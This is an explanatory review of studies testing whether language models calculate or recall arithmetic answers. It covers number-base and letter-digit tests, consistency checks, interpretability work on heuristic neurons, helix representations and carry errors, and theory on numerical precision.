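Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation for their new problems. It combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using the four basic operations. They generated 1,000 problems at each length from 1 to 20 operations, all after the release of Qwen2.5.

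With the usual chat format, the Qwen2.5 models' accuracy declined gradually as the number of operations grew. Without it, accuracy peaked at three operations and then declined. The researchers took this decline as a sign that the models had not memorized the problems and so had some real ability to calculate, despite their suspect scores on MATH-500. But slips and heuristics would both produce such a decline, so it doesn't show which method the models used.

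Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards improved its score on MATH-500 but did not reliably improve its score on RandomCalculation. The researchers think this training helped the model retrieve answers it had already memorized, because random rewards could not have taught it mathematics. Part of the improvement on MATH-500 was probably due to format, because before this training the model scored 72.2% without the chat format and 50.6% with it.

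A problem generated after a model was trained can still be in its training data if there are few possible problems of that kind. Two whole numbers from 0 to 100 and a choice of four operations give only about 41,000 one-step problems, and many of them are surely in any large training text. Eleven such numbers joined by ten operations give about 10²⁸ problems, even in one fixed arrangement, so a random one is almost certainly new to the model.

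Parts of a new problem can still be familiar. One of the five-step examples is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81² = 8586.00036544592

The squares are 2,025 and 6,561, which add up to 8,586. The rest of the expression contributes less than 0.0004, so a model that had memorized the two squares could get very close to the answer with a single addition, even if the whole problem was not in its training data.

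### What large random numbers rule out

A model that adds or multiplies random ten-digit numbers correctly can't be recalling whole answers, because there are too many pairs to store. This argument doesn't depend on access to the training data, so it also applies to closed models. It is weaker for three- and four-digit numbers.

A model could still use stored pieces when the test numbers are large and random, such as the 100 single-digit products in the times tables. A model that reads three digits as one token could store larger pieces. For 417256 + 305128, it could recall that 417 + 305 = 722 and 256 + 128 = 384, then join the results to get 722384. There are a million pairs of three-digit blocks, or two million cases if each can also receive a carry. A large model could store all of these, and some, such as 256 + 128, are common in writing about computers. Getting long sums right therefore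 doesn't show that a model works digit by digit.

Choosing digits at random makes famous numbers such as 123456789 very unlikely, but some three-digit blocks in a long number may still appear more often in the training data than others. To see whether this matters, a tester can record the blocks and check whether errors are more common with the rarer ones.

A model may have seen a question's format in training even if it hasn't seen the numbers. GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit additions rose from 34.2% to 80.2% when the prompt included solved examples, though these did not contain the answers to the test problems. Training on one kind of question can also raise scores on new questions of that kind. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a set of reasoning puzzles, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. A model trained on millions of generated sums in the form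 "A + B =" may add new numbers well in that form but less well in a table or a sentence, so checking for this requires testing it in several formats.

Testers should also write new problems for each test and keep them private until the test is over. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of the test problems from ZebraLogic, a published set of logic puzzles, word for word in Olmo 3's fine-tuning data. Olmo 3's developers had reported results on ZebraLogic, and have since corrected the error.

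## Changing the problem so that remembered answers do not help

A tester can also make remembered answers useless by keeping the method the same and changing something familiar about the problem, such as the number base, the symbols for the digits or the order of the operands. If the model does equally well on the changed problems, its method doesn't depend on the familiar feature. If it does worse, it may have relied on that feature, or the changed problems may be harder. Much of the argument over these tests is about how to tell these explanations apart.

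### One sum in two bases

We usually write numbers in base 10, which has ten digits and places worth 1, 10, 100 and so on. Base 9 has the digits 0 to 8 and places worth 1, 9, 81 and so on. For example, 147 in base 9 means 81 + 36 + 7, which is 124 in base 10. Column addition works the same way in both bases, except that in base 9 we carry when a column reaches 9 instead of 10.

| Column of 147 + 255 | Base 10 | Base 9 |
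|---|---|---|
| Units: 7 + 5 = 12 | 10 + 2, so write 2 and carry 1 | 9 + 3, so write 3 and carry 1 |
| Middle: 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 | 10 + 0, so write 0 and carry 1 | 9 + 1, so write 1 and carry 1 |
| Left: 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | Write 4 | Write 4 |
| Answer | 402 | 413 |

A model that ignores the base answers 402. A model that has learned column addition as a general method should get 413.

A high score in base 9 is therefore good evidence of a general procedure, but a low score is weaker evidence against one. Column addition uses 200 single-column cases in base 10, and a model may have memorized those but still have to work out the 162 cases in base 9. It would then do badly in base 9 even though it adds in base 10 by following a procedure rather than recalling whole sums.

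### Addition in five bases

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave four models 1,000 two-digit additions in each of the bases 8, 9, 10, 11 and 16. Bases above 10 use letters as extra digits, starting with A for ten. For bases other than 10, the researchers kept only sums whose answer differs from the base-10 answer, so a model that ignored the base would score zero.

They also checked whether each model understood the base by asking it which number comes after a given one. Half of the 200 questions used numbers ending in the base's largest digit, such as 18 in base 9, which is followed by 20. The other half used numbers ending in 0, where the next number is written the same way in every base. A model that ignored the base would therefore score about 50%.

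| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, sums | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4, sums, asked to think step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4, check | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, sums | 8.3% | 6.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 17.7% |
| GPT-3.5, check | 96.5% | 77.0% | 100% | 56.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude 1.3, sums | 22.3% | 0.2% | 99.8% | 6.6% | 32.4% |
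| Claude 1.3, check | 64.5% | 47.5% | 100% | 41.0% | 77.5% |

Claude scored 47.5% on the base-9 check, about what it would get by ignoring the base, so its 0.2% on the sums is weak evidence about whether it could add in base 9. GPT-4's results are more informative because it scored 90% on the check, which means it got at least 80 of the 100 harder questions right. It still got fewer than a quarter of the base-9 sums right.

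The researchers chose the sums in a way that made the other bases slightly harder. Every sum in base 8 or 9 has a carry, while about a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 10 have none. But GPT-4 got all the base-10 sums right, including those with carries, so this doesn't explain why it did worse in the other bases.

The differences among the other bases are stronger evidence of reliance on memory than the gap with base 10 is. Base 16 has 512 single-column cases and base 11 has only 242, but every model did better in base 16. Every model also did better in base 8 than in base 9, by 59 percentage points in GPT-4's case, though they are almost equally hard. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, but hardly anyone uses 9 or 11. The models' accuracy seems to have depended on how often a base appeared in their training data, much as GPT-J's accuracy depended on how common a number was.

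Wu and colleagues also tested longer numbers with the step-by-step prompt. From two digits to four, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 83.4% in base 10 and from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues attribute the slower decline in base 10 to memorization, but a procedure applied with some errors would also produce a slower decline. If the error rate per column is constant, doubling the number of columns should square the accuracy. This predicts 14.9% for four-digit sums in base 9, almost exactly the measured result, but 96.4% in base 10, well above the measured 83.4%.

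All these scores come from early 2023 models. Later benchmarks still use other bases. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) pairs base-10 sums with sums in bases such as 8 and 16. *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025) reports a mistake DeepSeek-V3 made in base 5, despite a hint about the base, solved examples and written steps. The model answered 422211 for 411 + 421200, instead of 422111.

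That mistake looks like a slip in real base-5 addition rather than a remembered base-10 answer, which would be 421611. In the only column that carries, 4 + 2 is 6, which is 11 in base 5, so the correct step is to write 1 and carry 1. DeepSeek-V3 carried correctly but wrote 2. However, this is the benchmark's own example, chosen to illustrate failure.

Two-digit sums in base 9 are probably easy for the newest reasoning models, and a few hundred short questions would settle it.

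### Common and rare calculations

Changing the base also changes the single-column facts. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) introduced a closer comparison, between common and rare versions of the same task. One of its tasks is to apply a linear function, which means multiplying a number by one constant and adding another.

Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the calculation is common in text. Multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31 takes the same steps but has no such use. For the input 45, the familiar formula gives 81 + 32 = 113 and the unfamiliar one gives 63 + 31 = 94. A model should do equally well on both if it calculates the answers, but better on the familiar formula if it remembers them from temperature tables.

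In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran five such comparisons on a preview version of OpenAI's o1. Five older models had each done much better on the common version of at least some tasks, but o1 scored about the same on both versions of every task. For the linear function, it also used almost the same number of tokens on both.

Near-equal scores may only mean that the questions were too easy. McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder, sorting words and decoding a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet, and o1 again did better on the common version of each. They did not make the linear function harder, but a tester could do so by using inputs with ten or twenty digits.

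### Digits replaced by letters

When Balter and colleagues presented products as images or audio, the models still had to work with ordinary digits. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits with letters in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*. Their prompt maps the digits 0 to 9, in order, to the letters u, d, a, i, h, v, e, y, r and c, so 147 + 255 = 402 becomes dhy + avv = hua. It also gives an addition table for the letters, the steps of column addition and two worked examples.

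The researchers generated 100,000 additions of numbers up to 2⁶⁴, which has 20 digits. These are some of the results:

| Model | Ordinary digits | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking | 99.2% | 56.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 74.2% | 27.2% |

The researchers conclude that models add by matching patterns rather than by following rules. The results show that skill with digits doesn't automatically transfer to letters, but several features of the test make the gap in performance between the two look larger than the difference in understanding.

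Many of the numbers are long, so even a moderate error rate ruins most answers. A model that gets 84% of columns right would get only about 7% of 15-digit sums right. Qwen2.5-7B got 29% of the letter sums with one to three digits right and almost none of the longer ones. (Another table in the paper puts the same model at 55% on the short sums, so the exact level is uncertain.)

Each column also takes more work. The addition table covers pairs of letters, but a column with an incoming carry has three numbers to add, so the model has to look up two sums. The tokens change as well. With this mapping, 4621 becomes "head", which a tokenizer may well turn into a single token, and the model then has to work out its letters before it can add. Putting spaces between the symbols in both the letter and digit versions would largely remove this problem.

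One variation, run on Qwen2.5-7B, used a shifted mapping in which digits stand for other digits. On sums with one to three digits, the model got 1.3% right, compared with 55% with letters and 85% with ordinary digits. Familiar sums therefore seem to interfere when the symbols still look like ordinary numbers. *Semantic Deception* (2025) tests a related kind of interference by placing additions in contexts whose meaning is increasingly distracting.

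### A + B and B + A

Yan and colleagues also asked for every sum in both orders, and counted a pair as a violation when a model got A + B right but B + A wrong. Some models produced more than 10,000 violations among 50,000 pairs.

That number sounds damning, but inaccurate models produce many violations whatever method they use. Suppose a model gets a share a of sums right, and its errors in the two orders are unrelated. Then it gets A + B right and B + A wrong in a(1 − a) of the pairs. This simple formula comes close to the counts at temperature 0, where a result had to occur in at least five of ten attempts:

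| Model | Accuracy | Violations expected from unrelated errors | Violations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.0% | 11,000 | 11,918 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.3% | 12,300 | 13,324 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0% | 7,100 | 7,442 |

So these counts add little to what the accuracy already tells us.

Yan and colleagues also counted violations that persisted over repeated attempts at temperature 0.7, meaning pairs that a model got right ten times out of ten in one order and failed in the other. Llama 3 8B had one such pair and Qwen2.5-7B had 151, but Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771, or 3.5% of all pairs. Independent errors would almost never split a pair this way, so the larger model probably used a method on these sums that depends on the order of the operands.

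### Stating the rules

For ordinary digits, the researchers added the rules of column addition to the prompt, with worked examples such as 1996 + 126. This made most of the models worse. Qwen2.5-7B's score for handling carries fell from 74.5% to an average of 45.0% over three such prompts. The model scored 72.1% when the prompt instead asked it to explain addition in its own words before calculating.

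These carry scores are less reliable than exact-match scores because another language model, Phi-4, judged whether the carries were right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99.8% on final answers but only 90.3% on carries. It could hardly have got so many answers right while mishandling the carries in a tenth of its sums, so Phi-4 must often have judged wrongly or had no written carries to judge.

The drop also doesn't show that models can't use stated rules, since Codex did much better on long sums with Zhou and colleagues' detailed prompt. Yan and colleagues' examples are shorter and leave the model to find the right digits in each number, which is harder when the numbers are long.

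### Multiplication in other numeral systems

Many languages have their own digits. In Persian, 123 is ۱۲۳, and in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Nepali, it is १२३. Both sets work exactly like ordinary digits and can replace them in a problem. Unlike the letters above, they already appear as digits in models' training text.

In an informal experiment in the summer of 2023, GPT-4 was asked to compute 168 products of three-digit numbers in each of several numeral systems, including Persian, Bengali, Devanagari, Thai, Burmese, Chinese and Roman. Each prompt contained only the problem. GPT-4 could read all the systems, since it got nearly every one- and two-digit product right.

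GPT-4 did surprisingly better with Persian digits than with ordinary ones, because it worded its replies differently. It usually answered a problem in Persian digits with an English sentence that repeated the question in ordinary digits, such as "The product of 373 and 323 is", followed by the result. It often answered a problem in ordinary digits with just the number. Replies that repeated the question were more accurate in general, and among those, accuracy was highest for problems in ordinary digits. GPT-4 did reasonably well with Persian, Bengali and Devanagari digits, and badly with Thai and Burmese ones.

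This is consistent with a model multiplying best in the notation most common in its training data. But the experiment tested only one model, which newer ones have long since replaced, and the comparison among replies that repeat the question covers only the problems that happened to get such replies. Answers counted as right in any numeral system, so GPT-4 could also have converted the problem to ordinary digits and multiplied those. A stricter test would specify the exact form of the reply, including the digits.

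### Whether people would do any better

People who add well in base 10 also make more mistakes in base 9 or with unfamiliar symbols, but this does not mean they memorized all their sums. Wu and colleagues reply to this objection that people might do worse under time pressure but could succeed with enough time to think and revise, though they did not test this hypothesis on people. Other controls can answer the objection more directly.

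| Control | What it addresses | Where it was used |
|---|---|---|
| Practice examples | The notation is new to the model | Up to 16 by Wu and colleagues, two by Yan and colleagues |
| Matched step counts | The changed problem takes more work | The linear functions in *Embers of Autoregression* and, nearly, bases 8 and 9 |
| Long written steps | The model has no time to work it out | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the models in Liu and colleagues' test |

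Practice made a large difference to GPT-4. The table shows its accuracy on two-digit sums when the prompt contained solved examples with written steps:

| Solved examples | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| 1 | 97.3% | 48.1% | 99.7% | 25.7% | 49.1% |
| 4 | 99.4% | 79.7% | 99.9% | 68.4% | 70.6% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |

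In base 8, four examples nearly closed the gap. Sixteen examples cover only a small part of the possible sums, so the model must have applied a method to the rest. In the other bases, a gap of 11 to 13 points remained. Wu and colleagues describe the improvement as leveling off, but errors in bases 11 and 16 still fell by about a third between 8 and 16 examples, so more examples might have narrowed the gap further.

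A single example made GPT-4 worse in bases 11 and 16, and the researchers suspect the letter digits are responsible. An example without letters, or without a carry, may also suggest the wrong rule, a problem Zhou and colleagues warned about in addition prompts.

Long written steps helped with the letters too. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model with extra training in long reasoning, got 27.2% of the letter sums right, while Llama 3.3 70B got 4.0%, even though the reasoning model was slightly worse with ordinary digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro got more than half of the letter sums right. A careful person with the letter table, paper and no time limit would probably do better, but confirming this would require data from people.

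The repeated-attempts test by Liu and colleagues combines several of these controls, because it includes base 7 as well as base 10 and lets every model write out long working. If a model's failures in base 7 come and go between attempts, it may be able to use the method but do so unreliably, like a person who is out of practice.

### Consistency checks with ordinary numbers

Some tests can use a familiar format because they ask related questions whose answers must be consistent with each other. GPT-5.2's answer of 10,314 for 127 × 82 (the correct product is 10,414) shows how they work.

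| Check | What to ask or calculate | What a correct set of answers satisfies |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the operands | 82 × 127 | The same product, 10,414 |
| Split one operand | 127 × 80 and 127 × 2 | 10,160 + 254 = 10,414 |
| Change one operand by 1 | 128 × 82 | 82 more, or 10,496 |
| Compare remainders modulo 9 | The digit sums of both operands and the answer | The remainders multiply correctly |

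The last check needs only the answer the model has already given. It uses the fact that a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. For 127 × 82, the digits of each factor sum to 10, which leaves 1, so the product must leave 1 × 1 = 1. The digits of 10,314 sum to 9, which leaves 0, so that answer is wrong. The digits of 10,414 sum to 10, which leaves 1 as required.

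In a problem of this size, an answer with a single missed carry always fails this check, because the error is a digit from 1 to 8 followed by zeros, which is never a multiple of 9. For example, forgetting the 5 carried from 7 × 8 = 56 makes the answer 500 too low. An answer with two digits swapped always passes, because swapping digits doesn't change their sum, as with 10,441 and 10,414. About one in nine random wrong answers also passes.

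These checks can show how errors arise, although a tester with a computer doesn't need them to score answers. If GPT-5.2 answered both 127 × 80 and 127 × 2 correctly, we would know that it can calculate the parts and that its error comes from combining them or from using some other method for the whole product.

We can interpret the results of swapping the operands by comparing them with what unrelated errors would produce. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time. If its errors in the two orders are unrelated, it gets both orders right in 64% of pairs, exactly one in 32% and neither in 4%. If it fails on the same pairs of numbers in either order, it gets both right in 80% and neither in 20%. The first pattern suggests random slips, and the second a heuristic that fails on particular numbers. Recall could make the model more accurate in the order that people usually write. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered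 42 for 1 × 21, so it would be a good model to test on 21 × 1.

Each related question should go in a separate prompt. Otherwise the model can copy its earlier answer, and its answers will agree even when they are all wrong.

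## Looking inside the model for the method it uses

The tests described so far use only a model's replies. With an open model, researchers can also record and change the numbers it computes while producing an answer. This can reveal the model's method even on two-digit sums, where accuracy alone can't.

### Switching parts off, swapping them and reading them

For each token, a model keeps a list of numbers (4,096 in GPT-J), and every layer adds to the numbers in that list. A layer has attention heads, which copy information from other tokens, and thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the token's list. The higher the activation, the more strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the list, and that pattern can raise the scores of particular answers.

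The simplest experiment is to switch off part of the model, by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many problems, and see which answers change.

Researchers can also copy activity from one problem to another. They run the model on "21 + 17 =", save the activity of one part, and insert it while the model works on "226 − 68 =". If the answer shifts from 158 toward 38, the answer depends on what that part computes.

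Finally, they can train a probe to read information from the activity, such as whether a column receives a carry. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Switching off and swapping are better evidence of use because they change the answer, though both can put the model in a state that no real problem would produce.

### Rules that each cover some of the problems

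Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, used all three methods on Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The prompts were bare problems in the four basic operations, with operands from 0 to 300. Every answer was a single token, so each model had to produce it in one forward pass.

In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the operands and the operation sign to the last token. Six heads were enough for addition, and multiplication needed 20. Neurons in the second half of the layers then produce the answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce correct answers.

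The researchers plotted which problems made each of these neurons fire. One neuron fires when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to results divisible by 8, results with a 5 in the tens place, or operands that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Another fires when the two numbers in a subtraction are equal, and it raises the score of 0.

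Several rules like these can together give an answer that no single one gives. For 226 − 68, suppose one rule favors numbers from 150 to 180 and another favors numbers ending in 8. That leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a third rule that favors a 5 in the tens place then selects 158. In practice, each neuron adds only a little to the scores, and the model outputs the number with the highest total. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a "bag of heuristics".

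The researchers don't specify how many heuristics contribute to each answer, but their experiments show how widely the computation is spread across them. When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and accuracy on other problems fell less. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose heuristics matched the problem brought accuracy close to zero.

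These results are hard to explain if the model recalls whole problems. If it had stored the answer to 226 − 68, there would be no reason for that answer to depend on neurons that also help with every other subtraction whose result lies between 150 and 180.

The researchers also compared 50 problems that Llama 3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, so the errors did not come from a shortage of rules. But in total, those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support.

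According to Nikankin and colleagues, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation follow at least one recognizable rule. The matching was fairly loose, since a neuron counted as following a rule if at least 60% of the problems the rule covers were among those where the neuron contributed most. The researchers also drew up the list of rules by looking at the neurons' patterns, and they acknowledge that people may see the categories they expect.

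### How Claude adds 36 and 59, and how it explains the answer

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar combination in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model developed by Anthropic, where they work. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out its last digit.

Two such paths can give an exact answer because any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the second finds that 6 + 9 ends in 5, the answer must be 95. The model doesn't need a separate step for the carry because the first path's estimate already includes it.

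When asked how it got the answer, Claude instead described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This is not surprising, because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and nothing in that training requires its explanation to match its own computation.

A tester should therefore not treat a model's description of its method as evidence of that method, especially if the description comes after the answer and so can't have contributed to it. But steps written before the answer can affect it, as Zhou and colleagues' test with faulty examples showed.

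### Numbers as positions on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a way for a model to hold a number's rough size and its last digit at the same time. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that a number a is stored approximately as

helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

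Here C is a fixed table of weights that spreads these nine values over the model's much longer list. The value a places the number on a line by its size. Each pair of cosine and sine places it on a circle, where positions repeat every T numbers. When T is 10, the numbers 6, 16 and 26 are at the same point, as on a clock with ten hours. A line combined with a circle makes a spiral, or helix.

Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. On the circle of 10, 36 is six tenths of a turn from the start and 59 is nine tenths. Together they make one and a half turns, which ends at 5. On the circle of 100, the same addition ends at 95.

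Neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on the circle of 100, so a small error there could turn 95 into 96. They are easier to tell apart on the circle of 10, where they are 36 degrees apart, and on the circle of 2, where they are on opposite sides. Only the line distinguishes 95 from 195, which are at the same point on every circle.

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, the researchers ran it on an addition problem with the wrong first operand and inserted activity for the right one. Inserting the real activity raised the correct answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the nine-value helix raised it by 7.21, or 86% as much, while a fit using ordinary powers of the operand raised it by only 3.09. The helix explains multiplication by 1.5 less well, recovering only 66% of the effect and doing worse than a general-purpose summary of the activity with the same number of values.

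In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two helices to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the helix of the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. The most important step, how the neurons build the sum's helix, is still unexplained. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons use identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they couldn't isolate that computation. They also say that the helix method may be only one of several the models use, and the evidence for it was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B.

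*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* describes a similar division of labor. Neurons mostly use slowly repeating features to estimate the size of the answer, while attention layers mostly use rapidly repeating ones to determine properties such as whether the answer is odd or even. Nikankin and colleagues point out that this work used models fine-tuned on arithmetic, so it is weaker evidence about models that are only prompted.

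The helix and the bag of heuristics may be two descriptions of the same neurons. A neuron that responds to one point on the circle with period 5 fires for every fifth number, which is a remainder rule in Nikankin and colleagues' terms. Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so their disagreement is partly about what to call the result.

### A group of neurons for each digit

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B, even though these models read a number like 347 as one token.

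They looked for neurons whose activation depends on the digits in one column. For example, 157 + 431, 237 + 361 and 767 + 211 all have 7 + 1 in the units, so a units neuron should respond to them in much the same way. They then swapped one group at a time between two sums:

| | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 347 + 231 | 578 |
| Source of the swapped activity | 261 + 512 | 773 |
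| Original problem with the units group swapped | | 573 |

Only the last digit changes, to the 3 from 773. In Llama 3 8B, swapping one column's group of neurons produced exactly the intended answer in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were only 15% to 33.5%. The groups in Llama 3 8B also include about 60% of the neurons in a layer, so many members probably contribute little.

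None of the sums in the main experiments had a carry, and three-digit addition without carries is just three separate single-digit sums. In a further test, the researchers took the units group from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, and inserted it into 347 + 231. This raised the probability of 572, which has the new units digit but no carry, much more than that of 582, which has both. The model must therefore handle carries somewhere else.

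Baeumel and colleagues suggest that many heuristics are parts of these groups. In a small check on Llama 3 8B, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 belonged to the hundreds group, and one that responds to even results belonged to the units group. If this holds generally, the heuristics are more organized than the word "bag" implies.

### A carry estimated with noise

*The Shape of Addition* focuses on the carry. In its main experiments, Qwen3-4B was given 10,000 sums of three 10-digit numbers and had to reply with only the result. The model reads and writes one digit per token. With three numbers, the carry into a column can be 0, 1 or 2.

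The researchers propose that the model does not work out this carry as a whole number. Instead, it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down. The potential Φ is the total of everything to the right of a column, measured in units of that column:

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

where r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits sum to 14 and the units digits to 11. The potential for the hundreds column is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits sum to 5, so the first digit of the answer, 651, is 6.

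If the estimate is slightly off, a potential of 1.51 still rounds down to 1, but a potential of 1.98 can easily become 2.01 and give the wrong carry. Errors should therefore cluster where the potential is near a whole number. The measured errors did so, with peaks near 1 and 2 and very few errors halfway between. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of an error is

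P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

where δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and Q(z) is the chance that a bell-curve value lies more than z standard deviations above its average. The best fit for Qwen3-4B was a σ of about 0.05.

This account could explain the close-carry errors that larger models make. Tests could distinguish it from the lookahead rule, under which a model guesses whenever the next column sums to 9. The table applies both to the first digit of sums of two numbers, using σ = 0.05 for illustration.

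| Problem | Carry potential | Errors from a noisy carry | Errors from one column of lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 + 140 = 490 | 0.90 | 2% | 50% |
| 352 + 142 = 494 | 0.94 | 12% | 50% |
| 352 + 146 = 498 | 0.98 | 34% | 50% |
| 352 + 149 = 501 | 1.01 | 42% | 50% |
| 352 + 157 = 509 | 1.09 | 4% | 0% |

A tester could tell the two accounts apart from the model's replies alone by grouping such sums by their units digits. Existing results favor the noisy carry. When the tens digits sum to 9 and the units digits are random, the noisy-carry account predicts that about 72% of first digits will be right. In the lookahead study, Mistral-7B got 74% right and Gemma-7B got 83.5%. The close match for Mistral is partly luck, because the value of σ used in the prediction comes from a different model and from sums of three numbers.

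The noise also grew with the number of operands, from 0.05 for three to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. At 0.25, even a potential halfway between two whole numbers gives the wrong carry about 5% of the time.

The researchers trained two probes to test whether the model still held the right information when it wrote a wrong digit. One reads the last digit of the column's own sum, and the other reads the carry potential. If the digit the model is about to write doesn't fit these two readings, a program replaces it with one that does. In the example above, a 5 in the hundreds place would not fit a column sum of 5 and a carry potential of 1.51, so the program would write 6.

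This check raised digit accuracy from 86.26% to 89.56%, and the share of completely correct answers from 28.1% to 32.4%. It corrected 30% of the wrong digits and introduced errors in about 2% of the right ones. The check needed some tolerance near whole numbers. Without it, the share of completely correct answers fell to 23.2%, because the potential that the probe reads is noisy too. The carry is the main source of errors, since supplying the true carry raised digit accuracy to 96.0%, compared with 90.5% for supplying the true column sum.

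The repairs are limited evidence that the model had encoded the right digit internally, because the probes are small networks with two hidden layers and may do some of the calculation themselves. A single probe trained to read the correct digit directly did almost as well, getting 30.0% of answers completely right. For the larger Qwen3-8B, on 12-digit numbers, that single probe raised the share of right answers from 56.3% to 64.4%, while the consistency check raised it only to 57.1%.

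The noisy-carry account also has no support outside addition. *The Shape of Addition* did not test multiplication, and Bolton and colleagues found that multiplication errors in small models do not cluster near close carries.

### How many bits each number gets

Rounding is one of many ways noise can enter a model's computation. Computers store each number in a fixed number of bits. The float32 format uses 32 bits, bfloat16 uses 16, and int4 uses 4, which is enough for only 16 distinct values. Companies often round a model's numbers to fewer bits to make it cheaper to run.

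In *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved how large a transformer with a fixed number of layers must be to give direct answers of any length. Here, "low precision" means the number of bits stays the same however long the input is, and "standard precision" means it grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

| Task | Size needed at low precision | Size needed at standard precision |
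|---|---|---|
| Adding two n-digit numbers | Grows no faster than n² | Constant |
| Adding many numbers | Grows faster than any power of the input size | Constant |
| Multiplying two n-digit numbers | Grows faster than any power of the input size | Grows no faster than n² |

The difference comes from the size of the running totals. When we add two numbers, no column total exceeds 19, however long the numbers are. When we multiply two 100-digit numbers, the middle column adds up 100 products of up to 81 each, totaling up to 8,100. A neuron with only a few bits can't hold that total, so the model has to spread it over many neurons. The proof shows that adding many numbers is at least as hard as deciding whether more than half of a long row of bits are 1s. A low-precision transformer of reasonable size and fixed depth can't decide this once the row is long enough.

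The theorem doesn't specify the length at which failure begins, so testers can't use it to predict whether a particular model should fail at four digits or at four thousand. It also applies only to direct answers. A model that writes out its working can add the partial products two at a time, and adding two numbers is the only task in the table that models can do well at low precision.

Feng and colleagues trained transformers with three and five layers from scratch and tested them on short numbers. On sums of two 32-digit numbers, models using 32-bit precision got 99.2% right and models using 16-bit precision got 94.1%. In multiplication, the accuracy of 16-bit models dropped markedly at three digits for those with three layers and at four digits for those with five.

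They also tested Llama 3.1 8B in bfloat16 and in a 4-bit version, with solved examples in the prompt and an instruction to show no steps. The 4-bit version was less accurate on every task, by nearly 20 points on longer sums of three numbers. This is weaker evidence for the theory than it seems, because the 4-bit method rounds the stored weights, whereas the theorem limits the precision of the numbers the model computes as it runs. The 4-bit version was also worse at adding two numbers, which the theorem gives no reason to expect.

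Feng and colleagues also measured GPT-4o, which got 93.3% of sums right when adding two numbers with up to 13 digits each, but only 38.5% when adding three numbers with up to nine digits each. Both problems have almost the same total number of digits, at most 26 and 27 respectively. The theory predicts that adding more numbers is harder, but so does the noisy-carry account, because its fitted noise grows with each extra number.

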